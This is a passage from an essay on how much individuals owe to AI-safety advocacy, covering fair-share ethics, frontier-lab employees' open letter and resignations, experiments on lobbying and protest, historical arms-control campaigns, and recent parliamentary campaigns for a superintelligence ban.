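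The nurse still has to decide how to spend her ten hours. Splitting them equally among four causes would leave her poorly informed about each. She might spend most of them on AI for a year, because few people in Ohio are working on it and Britain's G20 presidency offers a real opening. She could keep two or three for health aid, where her own experience counts, whenever a vote is close. If she then learned that a factory in her town was about to ship weapons to an army that bombs villages, she would have good reason to set both aside for a while and find out whether anyone could stop the shipment.

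## Who owes more, and how much must they give up?

The nurse in Ohio chose ten hours a month based on what she could spare. If 100,000 Americans each did the same, they would give 12 million hours a year. The roughly 240 million eligible voters in the country could supply those hours by giving three minutes each per year. Most of them won't, and equal shares would be unfair even if they did, because a night cleaner with three children would owe as much as the chief scientist of OpenAI.

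In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) uses clothes made in sweatshops to explain four considerations for judging one's share of responsibility. A large retailer has more *power* over factory conditions than a shopper does, so it should do more. Shoppers in rich countries are *privileged*, because they benefit from cheap clothes and could pay more without hardship. The workers have the strongest *interest* in change. Young thought this gave them some responsibility too, partly because outsiders who campaign without them may make their lives worse. A student union or a church has *collective ability*, because its members can act together without first finding one another.

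Caney (2014), in *Two Kinds of Climate Justice*, adds a duty to get other people to do their part. Climate change gives people first-order responsibilities, such as burning less coal. Anyone with the power to make others burn less, perhaps by passing a law or making clean energy cheaper, also has what Caney calls a second-order responsibility to use that power. Caney reaches this conclusion by asking who could prevent the harm, rather than how to divide the burden fairly.

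With frontier AI, the developers and the governments that could restrain them have the first-order duties. Most other people have only second-order duties, so what they owe depends a good deal on whom they can influence. A popular novelist who has never used a chatbot has little connection to the AI race, but on Caney's view she would owe a lot if ministers read her columns.

| Position | Power | Privilege | Interest in an agreement | Collective ability |
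|---|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen | A vote in the country with the leading developers | AI shares in many pensions | Safety, but savings may suffer | High |
| Chinese citizen | Little, outside official circles | Some gains from a growing industry | Safety | Low, because independent groups are risky |
| Citizen of a state without developers | Usually small | Varies | Safety, and a say in decisions made abroad | High in democracies |
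| Well-known researcher or public figure | An audience and access to officials | Often high | Safety, and a reputation to protect | Professional bodies |
| Insider | Inside knowledge and scarce skills | High pay and shares | Safety, but also the value of the shares | High |

### Citizens of different countries

Among people with no special role, Americans probably owe the most. They can vote out the politicians who oversee the leading developers, and they can organise freely. Many of them also profit from the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that hopes for AI now support roughly 40% of the stock market. A slowdown could therefore shrink a retired teacher's pension. That gives her a selfish reason to oppose an agreement, but on Young's view she should do more because part of her income comes from the race. An American who rents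 and has no savings hasn't profited this way and owes less.

In China, the police can detain people for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence vague enough to cover an online petition. A student in Chengdu has no duty to start a public campaign for inspections, because she could lose her university place or her freedom, with little chance of changing the government's mind. Xi has called for human control of AI, so the subject isn't forbidden, and she can probably study how to test models or write about it in approved journals. A scientist who advises a ministry can do much more. Dout and Obst, in *Individual Responsibility and the Ethics of Hoping*, similarly argue that the duty to act for climate justice falls differently on advantaged and oppressed people.

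Americans can't do a Chinese citizen's part for her, because another letter to a senator puts no pressure on Beijing. But foreigners can make it easier for Chinese people to contribute. A professor in Boston who invites Chinese colleagues to work on inspection methods offers them a safer way to help than signing a petition. She should also be careful about publishing their names.

People in countries without frontier developers differ widely in how much influence they have through their governments. Kenya's government has no direct power over any developer. The Dutch government controls exports by ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, so Dutch voters have some influence over how fast anyone can build AI. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in the big American technology companies, and it votes at their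 annual meetings. Britons will soon have unusual influence for a year, while their government leads the G20.

McKeown builds on Young's work in *Individuals as Agents of Justice* and argues that responsibility for justice means taking part in global civil society, the campaigns and associations that work across borders. This may be the better route for the teacher in Nakuru, because an international federation of teachers' unions could ask the American government a question that Kenya's foreign ministry would rather not raise.

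### People with a public voice

A famous economist can easily get a minister's attention. In July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and other economists published a statement on AI called "We Must Act Now". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that it began with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, and was soon approaching 2,000.

Signing a statement takes a few minutes, so being busy is a poor excuse. But the 1,900th signature adds little, and a Nobel Prize for work on labour markets doesn't make someone an expert on inspecting data centres. Influential people owe the most when they know something few others do. A retired weapons inspector who explains to a committee how to find things a government wants to hide may do more good than another laureate's signature. People with large audiences also have to take more care, since many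 people will believe them when they are wrong.

### People who build the systems

Insiders, who work or have worked at companies building frontier AI, have a great deal of power and privilege. Many also have a first-order duty because they help to create the risk. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a group of insiders argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out.

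On 28 July a much larger group published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are worried about AI that does the research for its own successors and improves faster than people can understand or control. They want companies and countries to have the option of slowing down together, because competition discourages each of them from doing it alone, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

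akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026), made that day, has 1,134 signers, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, several of Anthropic's co-founders and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. So did a recruiter and some data engineers. They were still a small minority of the staff. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count based on LinkedIn figures, which puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

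The signers disagree about what they want. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, distrusts early and sweeping government powers over AI, but he signed because he thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down.

Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI agreed that the world may at some point need to pace frontier development, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

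Critics quickly questioned whether the signers were acting out of self-interest. Scott (2026), writing for Truthout when the list had passed 1,300 names, argues that the largest companies could shape the resulting rules and set barriers that smaller competitors can't overcome. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects similar complaints and a blunter one, that the signers want the government to stop work they could stop doing themselves. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the Google engineer O'Callahan (2026) replies that everyone he knows on the list is sincere.

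He is probably right, but that doesn't answer Scott, who accepts that many signers may be sincere and worries about what their employers will do. A government that acts on the statement should keep the companies from writing the tests they will have to pass. The charge of self-interest would be less convincing if the signers had called for a real slowdown, which would probably cut the value of their own shares. But the statement didn't ask for one, so signing it put little of that money at risk. Axios reports that Sam Altman has said OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording.

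### Is a signature enough?

Signing may be a fair share of the work for a recruiter with no say over research, especially if she also talks to colleagues. Even signing takes some nerve, since 267 signers were anonymous on the day of publication, and some evidently thought being named could hurt them despite the statement's senior support.

Signing is only a small part of what a chief executive or chief scientist owes. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to begin designing ways to pace development voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws call on the companies to immediately set up an agreed system for pacing development. Competition law may limit what rivals can promise one another, as an OpenAI signer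 has pointed out. That is a good reason to want the government involved, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing which test results would make it halt a training run.

Employees can also support proposals that would hurt their employers. The Los Angeles Times reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence. Scholz, who had also signed the July statement, said that he wasn't speaking for Google and that an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present path. Their support is unlikely to be company strategy, since the bill would stop much of what both companies hope to do.

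### Stay or resign?

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, signed in July and resigned about six weeks later. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well and raced anyway. He urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down.

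Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) adds that Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have been entitled to any Anthropic shares. He kept his shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

His post had over 115 million views within days. Sanders cited it when he promised his bill, according to Common Dreams, and Amodei then said development needed to slow down. Few engineers could have achieved as much by staying quietly at work. But later resignations may well have less effect. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) describes the departure of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and thought the companies were far too confident that they could fix problems as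 they arose. Robinson admitted that such announcements had become "something of a cliché", as quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

The main argument for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly backed some of his claims and did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, said the company had no plan yet for achieving that with superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers can only nudge AI towards better behaviour. If both men left, Anthropic would keep building AI with two fewer people willing to say such things. International inspectors would also need people inside the companies who notice problems and are willing to report them.

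Unfortunately, almost anyone can argue that someone worse would take their place. Marks says that developers keep going partly because they fear less responsible competitors, and an engineer who stays because her replacement would be worse reasons the same way. Her high pay also gives her an incentive to believe the argument.

The argument for staying at an AI company is much stronger for some jobs than for others. Suppose an engineer makes training runs faster and her replacement would be nine-tenths as good. Resigning would remove only a tenth of her contribution to the AI race, but staying wouldn't make anyone safer. If a safety researcher resigns, the company may lose a warning that nobody else would have given.

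Insiders have no general duty to resign. But an engineer has a strong reason to leave if her work mainly speeds up a race she thinks is wrong, and she can neither move to safety work nor object from the inside. Someone who stays to keep her influence should decide in advance what would make her leave, and tell a friend who will hold her to it, because otherwise she can always find a reason to stay longer.

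Resigning is also much harder for some people than for others. An engineer on an H-1B work visa who resigns usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the United States. A co-founder who already owns her shares could leave without giving up anything she needs. But she may also be able to do the most by staying, and if she does, her colleagues can fairly expect her to show what her influence has achieved.

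### How much can the duty cost?

Rawls didn't specify how much the natural duty of justice can require people to give up, and it makes sense to let the limit rise with the stakes. A passer-by should ruin a good suit to save a drowning child, but needn't lose a leg. An insider may have to accept an awkward meeting or a missed promotion, while someone who would lose her right to live in the country has a much better excuse for keeping quiet.

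Liam Murphy proposes a different limit in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He thinks beneficence never requires us to sacrifice more than it would if everyone did their part. If the nurse's share of the AI campaign would be three minutes when all voters helped, she doesn't have to give ten hours a month when the others do nothing. Murphy applies the limit to beneficence as a whole, so she would still owe her share of the work on malaria and other causes.

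The usual reply to Murphy's principle is a rescue case. Two children are drowning and two adults are on the bank. One adult walks away, and the other pulls out a child. By Murphy's principle, she has done her share and may leave the second child to drown, which few people can accept. She can fairly complain about doing all the work, but her complaint is against the man who walked away, and the child shouldn't die because of it.

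Dout and Obst argue that individual citizens owe more when institutions fail more badly. That seems right for AI too, within limits. Some people will always do nothing, and if their inaction could increase what the rest of us owe indefinitely, the most conscientious would have to give up everything. Caney's second-order duty suggests that much of the extra work should go into persuading those who do nothing.

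Part of the burden is psychological. After a talk on climate duties, someone told Dout or Obst that they didn't worry about their own emissions because the subject was "just too depressing". If that were a good excuse, it would release people even from signing a petition. Dout and Obst reply that citizens should act as if a better future were possible, even when they doubt it will come, because public despair makes injustice more likely to continue. This is too strict for someone whose anxiety about AI makes her ill, and she may leave the subject to others, but most people would face no more than an uneasy evening.

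### A parent with two jobs and a wealthy donor

A mother who works 60 hours a week in two jobs, sleeps for 49 and spends about 50 on travel, housework and her children has about nine of the week's 168 hours left. Ten hours of campaigning a month would take up about a quarter of that time, and if she missed a shift to visit a senator, she might not be able to pay the rent.

She owes far less than the nurse. She can think about AI when she votes, mention it when her union asks what matters to its members, and perhaps send one short message in a year when Congress is considering an agreement. If one of her children falls ill that year, she can skip the message, and nobody could fairly complain.

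A woman with $50 million who earns a 4% return receives $2 million a year. If tax takes $500,000 and she lives on another $500,000, she can give away $1 million every year without reducing her fortune. A fair-share rule applied to AI alone would require almost nothing of her. American households own roughly $180 trillion, so if they paid for a $100 million campaign in proportion to their wealth, her share would be about $28. But most of them will pay nothing, and she could give a thousand times her share, about $28,000, without noticing the loss.

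Her $1 million could save about 200 lives at $5,000 each, or pay five or six people to work out how to inspect data centres. She may choose between these, as the nurse may with her hours, but she can't use cost as a reason to do neither. Giving away all her spare income would still leave her with the whole $50 million, and it is hard to see why she shouldn't give some of that too. A better reason for caution is that a small AI group might waste a sudden large donation, or start saying whatever its one large donor wants to hear. If she owns shares in AI companies, she should tell the groups she funds.

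## Which kinds of advocacy change what governments do?

The nurse's ten hours a month and the wealthy woman's $1 million will do good only if the advocacy they support works. The calculation of what one person's effort is worth rested on the assumption that 100,000 campaigners could raise the chance of an agreement by one percentage point. Nobody has measured anything like that, but political scientists have tested several campaign tactics, and historians have studied earlier campaigns for treaties on dangerous weapons.

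### Calls from voters and briefings from lobbyists

In 2011, campaigners in Michigan wanted a law requiring every public school to adopt a policy on bullying. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, turned part of the campaign into an experiment by randomly choosing which state legislators would hear from constituents. A consulting firm phoned voters in those legislators' districts, told them about the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Across Michigan's 110-member House, a shift of that size would add about 13 votes.

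The campaign aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator, and the larger numbers worked no better than the smallest, according to Bergan. At 22 calls each, it took roughly 180 calls to gain one extra vote. Emails seemed to require fewer messages per extra vote in an earlier experiment in New Hampshire. Messages from constituents there raised support for smoke-free workplaces by about 20 points, MSUToday (2023) reports. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that legislators received an average of three messages each, or one extra vote for every 15 emails.

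Votes are probably not usually that easy to win. Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the 12-point estimate is imprecise. Bergan also notes that the bill got little publicity and the parties had no clear positions on it, and expects calls to matter less on well-known, polarising issues.

Lobbyists did much worse in four experiments in two state legislatures, reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). In the first, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed randomly chosen legislators face to face on bills to help veterans, and a member of the legislature's staff briefed others on the same bills. In the other three, a private college's lobbyist or the president of a colleges' association sent legislators research on education spending and asked them to tweet their support.

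| Experiment | Who made contact | Outcome | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Constituents, by email | Votes on smoke-free workplaces | +20 |
| Michigan | Constituents, by phone | Vote on the bullying bill | +12 |
| Southern state, 2016 (81 legislators) | Veteran, in person | Co-sponsoring veterans' bills | −1.2 |
| The same | Legislative staffer, in person | Co-sponsoring veterans' bills | +4.0 |
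| Northern state, 2016 (210 legislators) | College lobbyist, by email | Supportive tweets | −1.4 |
| Northern state, 2017 (206 legislators) | College lobbyist, by email and post | Supportive tweets | −0.9 |
| Northern state, 2018 (196 legislators) | Association president, by email | Supportive tweets | 0 |

None of the effects in the last five rows is statistically distinguishable from zero. Camp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the staffer persuaded legislators and the veteran did not. Their figures support this only weakly. Legislators backed 27% of the bills the staffer explained to them, compared with 16% in the control group, but the staffer presented two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for that reduces the effect to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

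The experiments conflict less than they seem to. A constituent's call gives a legislator a hint about the next election, while a lobbyist's briefing mostly supplies facts about a bill. An experiment by Yan (2020), described by Camp and colleagues, compared the two sources directly. It found no effect from a call by an interest group's employee, but some evidence that calls from constituents had an effect.

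The studies also differ in timing and measurement. Camp and colleagues began their experiments when the bills were largely finished, and they think lobbyists may have more influence while a bill is being drafted or a committee is deciding whether to take it up. Tweets are a poor measure if hardly any legislators send them, and in the 2018 experiment no legislator did. In 2016 and 2017 the lobbyist also asked the comparison group to tweet, so those experiments tested the effect of the research report, not the request. Setting may matter too. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying did increase legislators' public support for a policy when it took place over dinner instead of in the capitol.

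Camp and colleagues add a more general reason to doubt large effects. Party leaders, journalists, donors, lobbyists and voters all try to influence the same decisions, and they can't all have a large effect every time. Legislators must ignore most appeals. So the typical effect of a few constituents' calls is probably well below 12 points, though likely still larger than that of a stranger with a fact sheet.

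### What happens to a letter in Washington

Congress receives far more mail than a state legislature. In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) reported that 22% of American adults said they had contacted their member in the past year, and estimated that the true share is about one in seven. A House district has around 600,000 adults, so even one in seven would mean more than 80,000 people a year, and a member would hardly notice 22 calls among that many.

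LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* describes how staff in 26 congressional offices handle messages from constituents. Junior employees log each message as for or against a particular bill, count the totals and send a standard reply. They think most messages are uninformed, too late or unrelated to the member's current work, and the contents rarely affect policy. Cheap email has made this worse. According to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, ten thousand messages now cost about as much to produce as a hundred, so staff can learn little from the number alone.

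Visits seem to be much more effective. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), a report by the Congressional Management Foundation (CMF), a non-profit that advises congressional offices, draws on nine of the foundation's surveys. In the 2015 survey, 94% of staff said that a visit from a constituent would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker. According to CMF training slides, 54% of staff thought constituents' visits had "a lot" of influence, compared with 7% for lobbyists' visits. Some 79% of staff would also find a constituent's personal story about a bill helpful, but only 18% often receive one.

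These are opinions, and people who work for politicians have an obvious reason to say that voters matter more than lobbyists. A society of association executives, whose members often organise such visits, helped pay for the report. Money also helps people get meetings. Scholars Strategy Network describes an experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who sought meetings with congressional offices and found that supposed donors got access more readily than ordinary constituents.

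Still, the surveys and the LegBranch findings are compatible, because the surveys concern visits to undecided lawmakers, while LegBranch covers the mass of calls and emails. A form letter about AI will probably be counted but not discussed. The nurse would do better to visit her senator's office in Ohio and, if she has seen an AI system put the wrong drug in a patient's notes on her ward, describe what happened. The senator may not know what people in his state think. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 state legislators polling on their own districts, and only about one in nine looked at it.

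### Changing minds and filling streets

Campaigners can also try to change voters' minds and hope that politicians notice. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla published an experiment in which canvassers in Miami talked to voters at their doors for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different. These voters became more accepting of transgender people than voters who had talked to a canvasser about recycling, and the change lasted at least three months.

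Later experiments with the same method, known as deep canvassing, found smaller effects. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a figure of 0.08 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of the public to about the 53rd. Ordinary campaigning does even less. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on how Americans vote in general elections was zero.

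Deep canvassing may be hard to apply to AI agreements. Almost everyone has felt judged, and a voter can use that experience to relate to an unfamiliar issue, but few people have a story about inspecting data centres. A trial by the research group Social Change Lab, which a policy advocate summarises in a reply to the same essay, gives some clues about what might work. About 3,500 people each read about one of eleven harms from AI. Unprompted, people raised job losses first, but reading about them did little to make anyone act. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did.

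The effects of protests are harder to study, because an angry town will hold bigger marches and also vote differently, even if the marches achieve nothing. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) addresses this by comparing places where it rained on 15 April 2009, when conservatives held Tea Party rallies across the United States, with places where it stayed dry. In the dry places, more people came and the local movement later grew stronger. Republicans also won more votes there in the 2010 elections, well over one extra vote for each additional protester, and members of Congress voted more conservatively.

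Protests can also backfire. Omar Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate the effect of violent protests. He found that they moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points towards the Republicans, possibly enough to decide that year's presidential election. Counties near peaceful civil rights protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 points towards the Democrats.

The method assumes that rain affects later votes only by keeping protesters at home. This may not hold, since Jonathan Mellon has listed nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather. The Tea Party may also have been unusual. Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022 and found that most hardly changed public opinion, with the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 as the main exception. A march about AI is most likely to matter if participants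 then start local groups, as many Tea Party protesters did, and if those groups can influence an upcoming election.

### Do these results carry over to foreign policy?

The experiments on contacting legislators were about bullying, smoking, veterans and student aid. State legislators can enact a smoking ban by voting for it, but the nurse's senator can't make an agreement with China. He can vote on a treaty only after a president has negotiated it, and approval takes 67 votes in the Senate. He has no vote on whether American and Chinese officials answer an incident line. Even a 12-point shift in the Senate would not produce an agreement if the president never signed one.

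Politicians pay attention to public opinion on foreign affairs, at least when the stakes are visible. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) presented members of Israel's parliament with a hypothetical crisis, and the members were considerably more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it. Public opinion may have less influence on AI agreements, because wars get constant news coverage while most voters will never hear about the rules for inspecting a data centre.

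The findings on contact apply best where Congress can act without the president taking the lead. Congress sets the small budget of the American body that tests AI models, and it could pay for research on verification. Few people have strong views on either issue, so both are much more like the Michigan bill than a ban on superintelligence is. We can learn almost nothing from the experiments about influencing the Chinese government, whose officials don't face competitive elections.

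### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for a pause in AI development may be the proposed nuclear freeze. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, with each side able to verify that the other had complied. The idea was easy to explain, and activists collected signatures and won resolutions in hundreds of towns. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York. That autumn ten states put a freeze to a vote, and nine approved it.

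The House of Representatives responded to the nuclear freeze movement in May 1983 by passing a freeze resolution, 278 votes to 149. The resolution was weaker than activists wanted, and later that month the House voted to release money for a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze, and in 1984 President Reagan easily defeated an opponent who supported one. In Europe, millions had marched against new American missiles, but NATO began deploying them in late 1983.

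Yet Reagan's policy did change. His administration opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, and in early 1984 he began to speak much more warmly about negotiating with Moscow. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which went further than a freeze by eliminating a whole class of missiles.

Historians disagree about how much of this the activists caused. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives them a great deal of credit. Jeffrey Knopf compared several periods of protest and concludes that protest helped bring American governments to negotiate. Beth Fischer puts more weight on Reagan's own alarm in 1983 at how easily a war might start by accident. Others credit Gorbachev most, though some of his advisers had learned from Western scientists who campaigned for arms control.

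The movement probably made talks politically attractive to Reagan sooner than they would otherwise have been, but a treaty of this kind probably would not have followed without a change of Soviet leader. Activists can have some influence on when their own government negotiates, but they usually have much less on whether the other government is ready to. The freeze also shows that a campaign can fail to win its main demand and still help to produce something better, so whether a particular bill passes is a poor test of whether a campaign worked.

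### The landmine ban

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and within five years it had more than a thousand member groups. Doctors and mine clearers showed officials what the weapons did to farmers and children long after a war had ended. Formal UN negotiations stalled because they required consensus. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them by inviting any willing state to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a complete ban. 122 states signed the treaty there in December 1997.

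The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize, and scholars generally give activists more credit for the mine ban than for the results of the freeze campaign. The activists put the issue on the agenda, provided much of the expertise and worked closely with the governments that led the negotiations. But their request was also easier to grant, because most of the countries that signed had little military need for anti-personnel mines, and a government could give up its own without waiting for a rival to do the same.

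The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. It still seems to have had some effect on countries outside it, since the United States used almost none of these mines in the three decades after 1991. But in 2024 the United States decided to supply them to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia.

A treaty on superintelligence among 122 countries without frontier developers would do little to change the race. The landmine campaign is a better model for what middle powers can do. A government in Britain's position, as host of the G20, could invite willing states to agree on how to report incidents and test models, and hope that this makes it awkward for the two leading powers to stay away. A ban would be harder to achieve because, like the nuclear freeze, it needs both rivals to agree.

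### What AI campaigners have achieved

ControlAI, the non-profit behind the British superintelligence bill, relies mainly on meeting lawmakers in person, the method that congressional staff rate most highly. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States (ControlAI, 2026). Over 110 British lawmakers had joined its call to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and ControlAI had helped bring about two debates in the House of Lords. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the Lords, has led the campaign there.

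ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the organisation first asked parliamentarians to acknowledge the problem, and saved its largest demand, a prohibition, until they understood the problem better. In Canada, its work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, at which its founder testified. Canadian MPs and senators from several parties have also signed a statement asking Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. This is the clearest case so far of AI campaigners getting legislators to ask for an international agreement.

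*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares how quickly the group has recruited lawmakers with the record of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. It concludes that funding more of this work is likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. But recruiting lawmakers is only a step towards changing policy. The Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, after well over half of all MPs had backed the campaign. The 110 lawmakers ControlAI has recruited would be fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that when more than 70 parliamentarians asked Prime Minister Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, the government replied that a ban was not the right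 approach.

It's also unclear how much ControlAI caused. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing on superintelligence are probably more worried than those who don't. According to Miotti, the letter to Burnham came three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his resignation might have prompted a letter by itself. But it's hard to gather 70 signatures in three days unless somebody already knows whom to contact and has a bill ready for them to support. ControlAI could learn much more about its influence by approaching lawmakers in random order and comparing the early ones with those it hadn't yet approached.

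In the United States, ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Sanders–Casar bill also calls for international agreements. That bill remains in committee in both chambers. The day after Democrats won control of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, said a pause on AI development and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that President Trump's policy rules out even mandatory licensing of new models.

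Voters also opposed AI data centres in most of the local ballots held that day. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash largely to electricity bills and noise, so these votes may not show support for the campaigners' cause. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the noise hasn't expressed a view about a treaty with China, and might be content if the company built it in the next county.

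### What the public wants

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let them measure how much each feature mattered when people had to choose between whole proposals.

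Safety mattered most to respondents. Proposals that put it first won about 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. Respondents also preferred international rules to national ones, but this effect was only about a quarter as large. That preference came from five of the seven countries, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

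So international coordination is least popular in the two countries whose agreement matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for international rules on AI in warfare than in policing or at work, which suggests that the public may be most willing to support an agreement to keep humans in charge of military decisions. Americans who want safety might also accept a deal with China if they came to believe that safety required one, but the experiment didn't test that argument.

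People can tell a pollster they want something without voting on it. A policy advocate who helps run the survey Americans on AI reports that 71% of Americans think AI smarter than people at most tasks is already here or likely. Yet when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% of answers mentioned AI, according to the political-will essay. A senator can safely ignore an opinion that 71% of his voters share if it decides almost none of their votes. But concern is rising. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would harm society went from 34% to 47% in the first half of 2025.

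### The money on the other side

Campaigners for AI agreements face much richer opponents. In 2023, senior officials at the European Commission held 97 meetings about AI, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group also counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists working on the EU's digital laws in 2025, more than one for each of the 720 members of the European Parliament. In the United States, a political fund called Leading the Future began in August 2025 to oppose candidates who favour strict state laws on AI. It started with over $100 million in commitments from technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

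The experiments by Camp and colleagues don't show that this money is wasted, because companies have many opportunities to influence a bill before it reaches the stage those experiments covered, and threatening to spend against a politician is quite different from emailing a fact sheet. But heavy spending can annoy voters. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI safety law, ran for Congress in 2026 while the industry openly campaigned against him. He lost by about four points. One of the essay's readers argues that the attacks helped him, because people had expected him to lose by ten or more, but one race isn't enough evidence to tell.

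Companies disagree about AI regulation. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports it. The donation helps balance the spending against regulation, but it also gives critics a reason to say that the safety campaign serves one company's interests.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, thinks the movement devotes far too little effort to persuading people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that governments and companies already know of many useful safety measures but don't apply them. The author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. American AI safety groups employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for every researcher.

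As evidence, the essay counts how many of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI mention particular dangers. "Cyber" appears in 518 of them, but only 32 mention biological risks, 15 mention superintelligence and one uses the word "takeover". A reader objected that people can discuss a danger without using a particular word. The reader had an AI model check every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The author accepted that searching for "takeover" was too narrow, but replied that only about nine submissions described a threat to humanity's existence.

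Either count shows how rarely these organisations raise the subject, but they may have thought about it without raising it. The author describes a group of about ten organisations that privately worried about catastrophe but sent an international consultation a joint text that named no risks, because they feared officials would stop reading. If organisations often stay silent for tactical reasons, a briefing that explains the danger may not get them to speak up.

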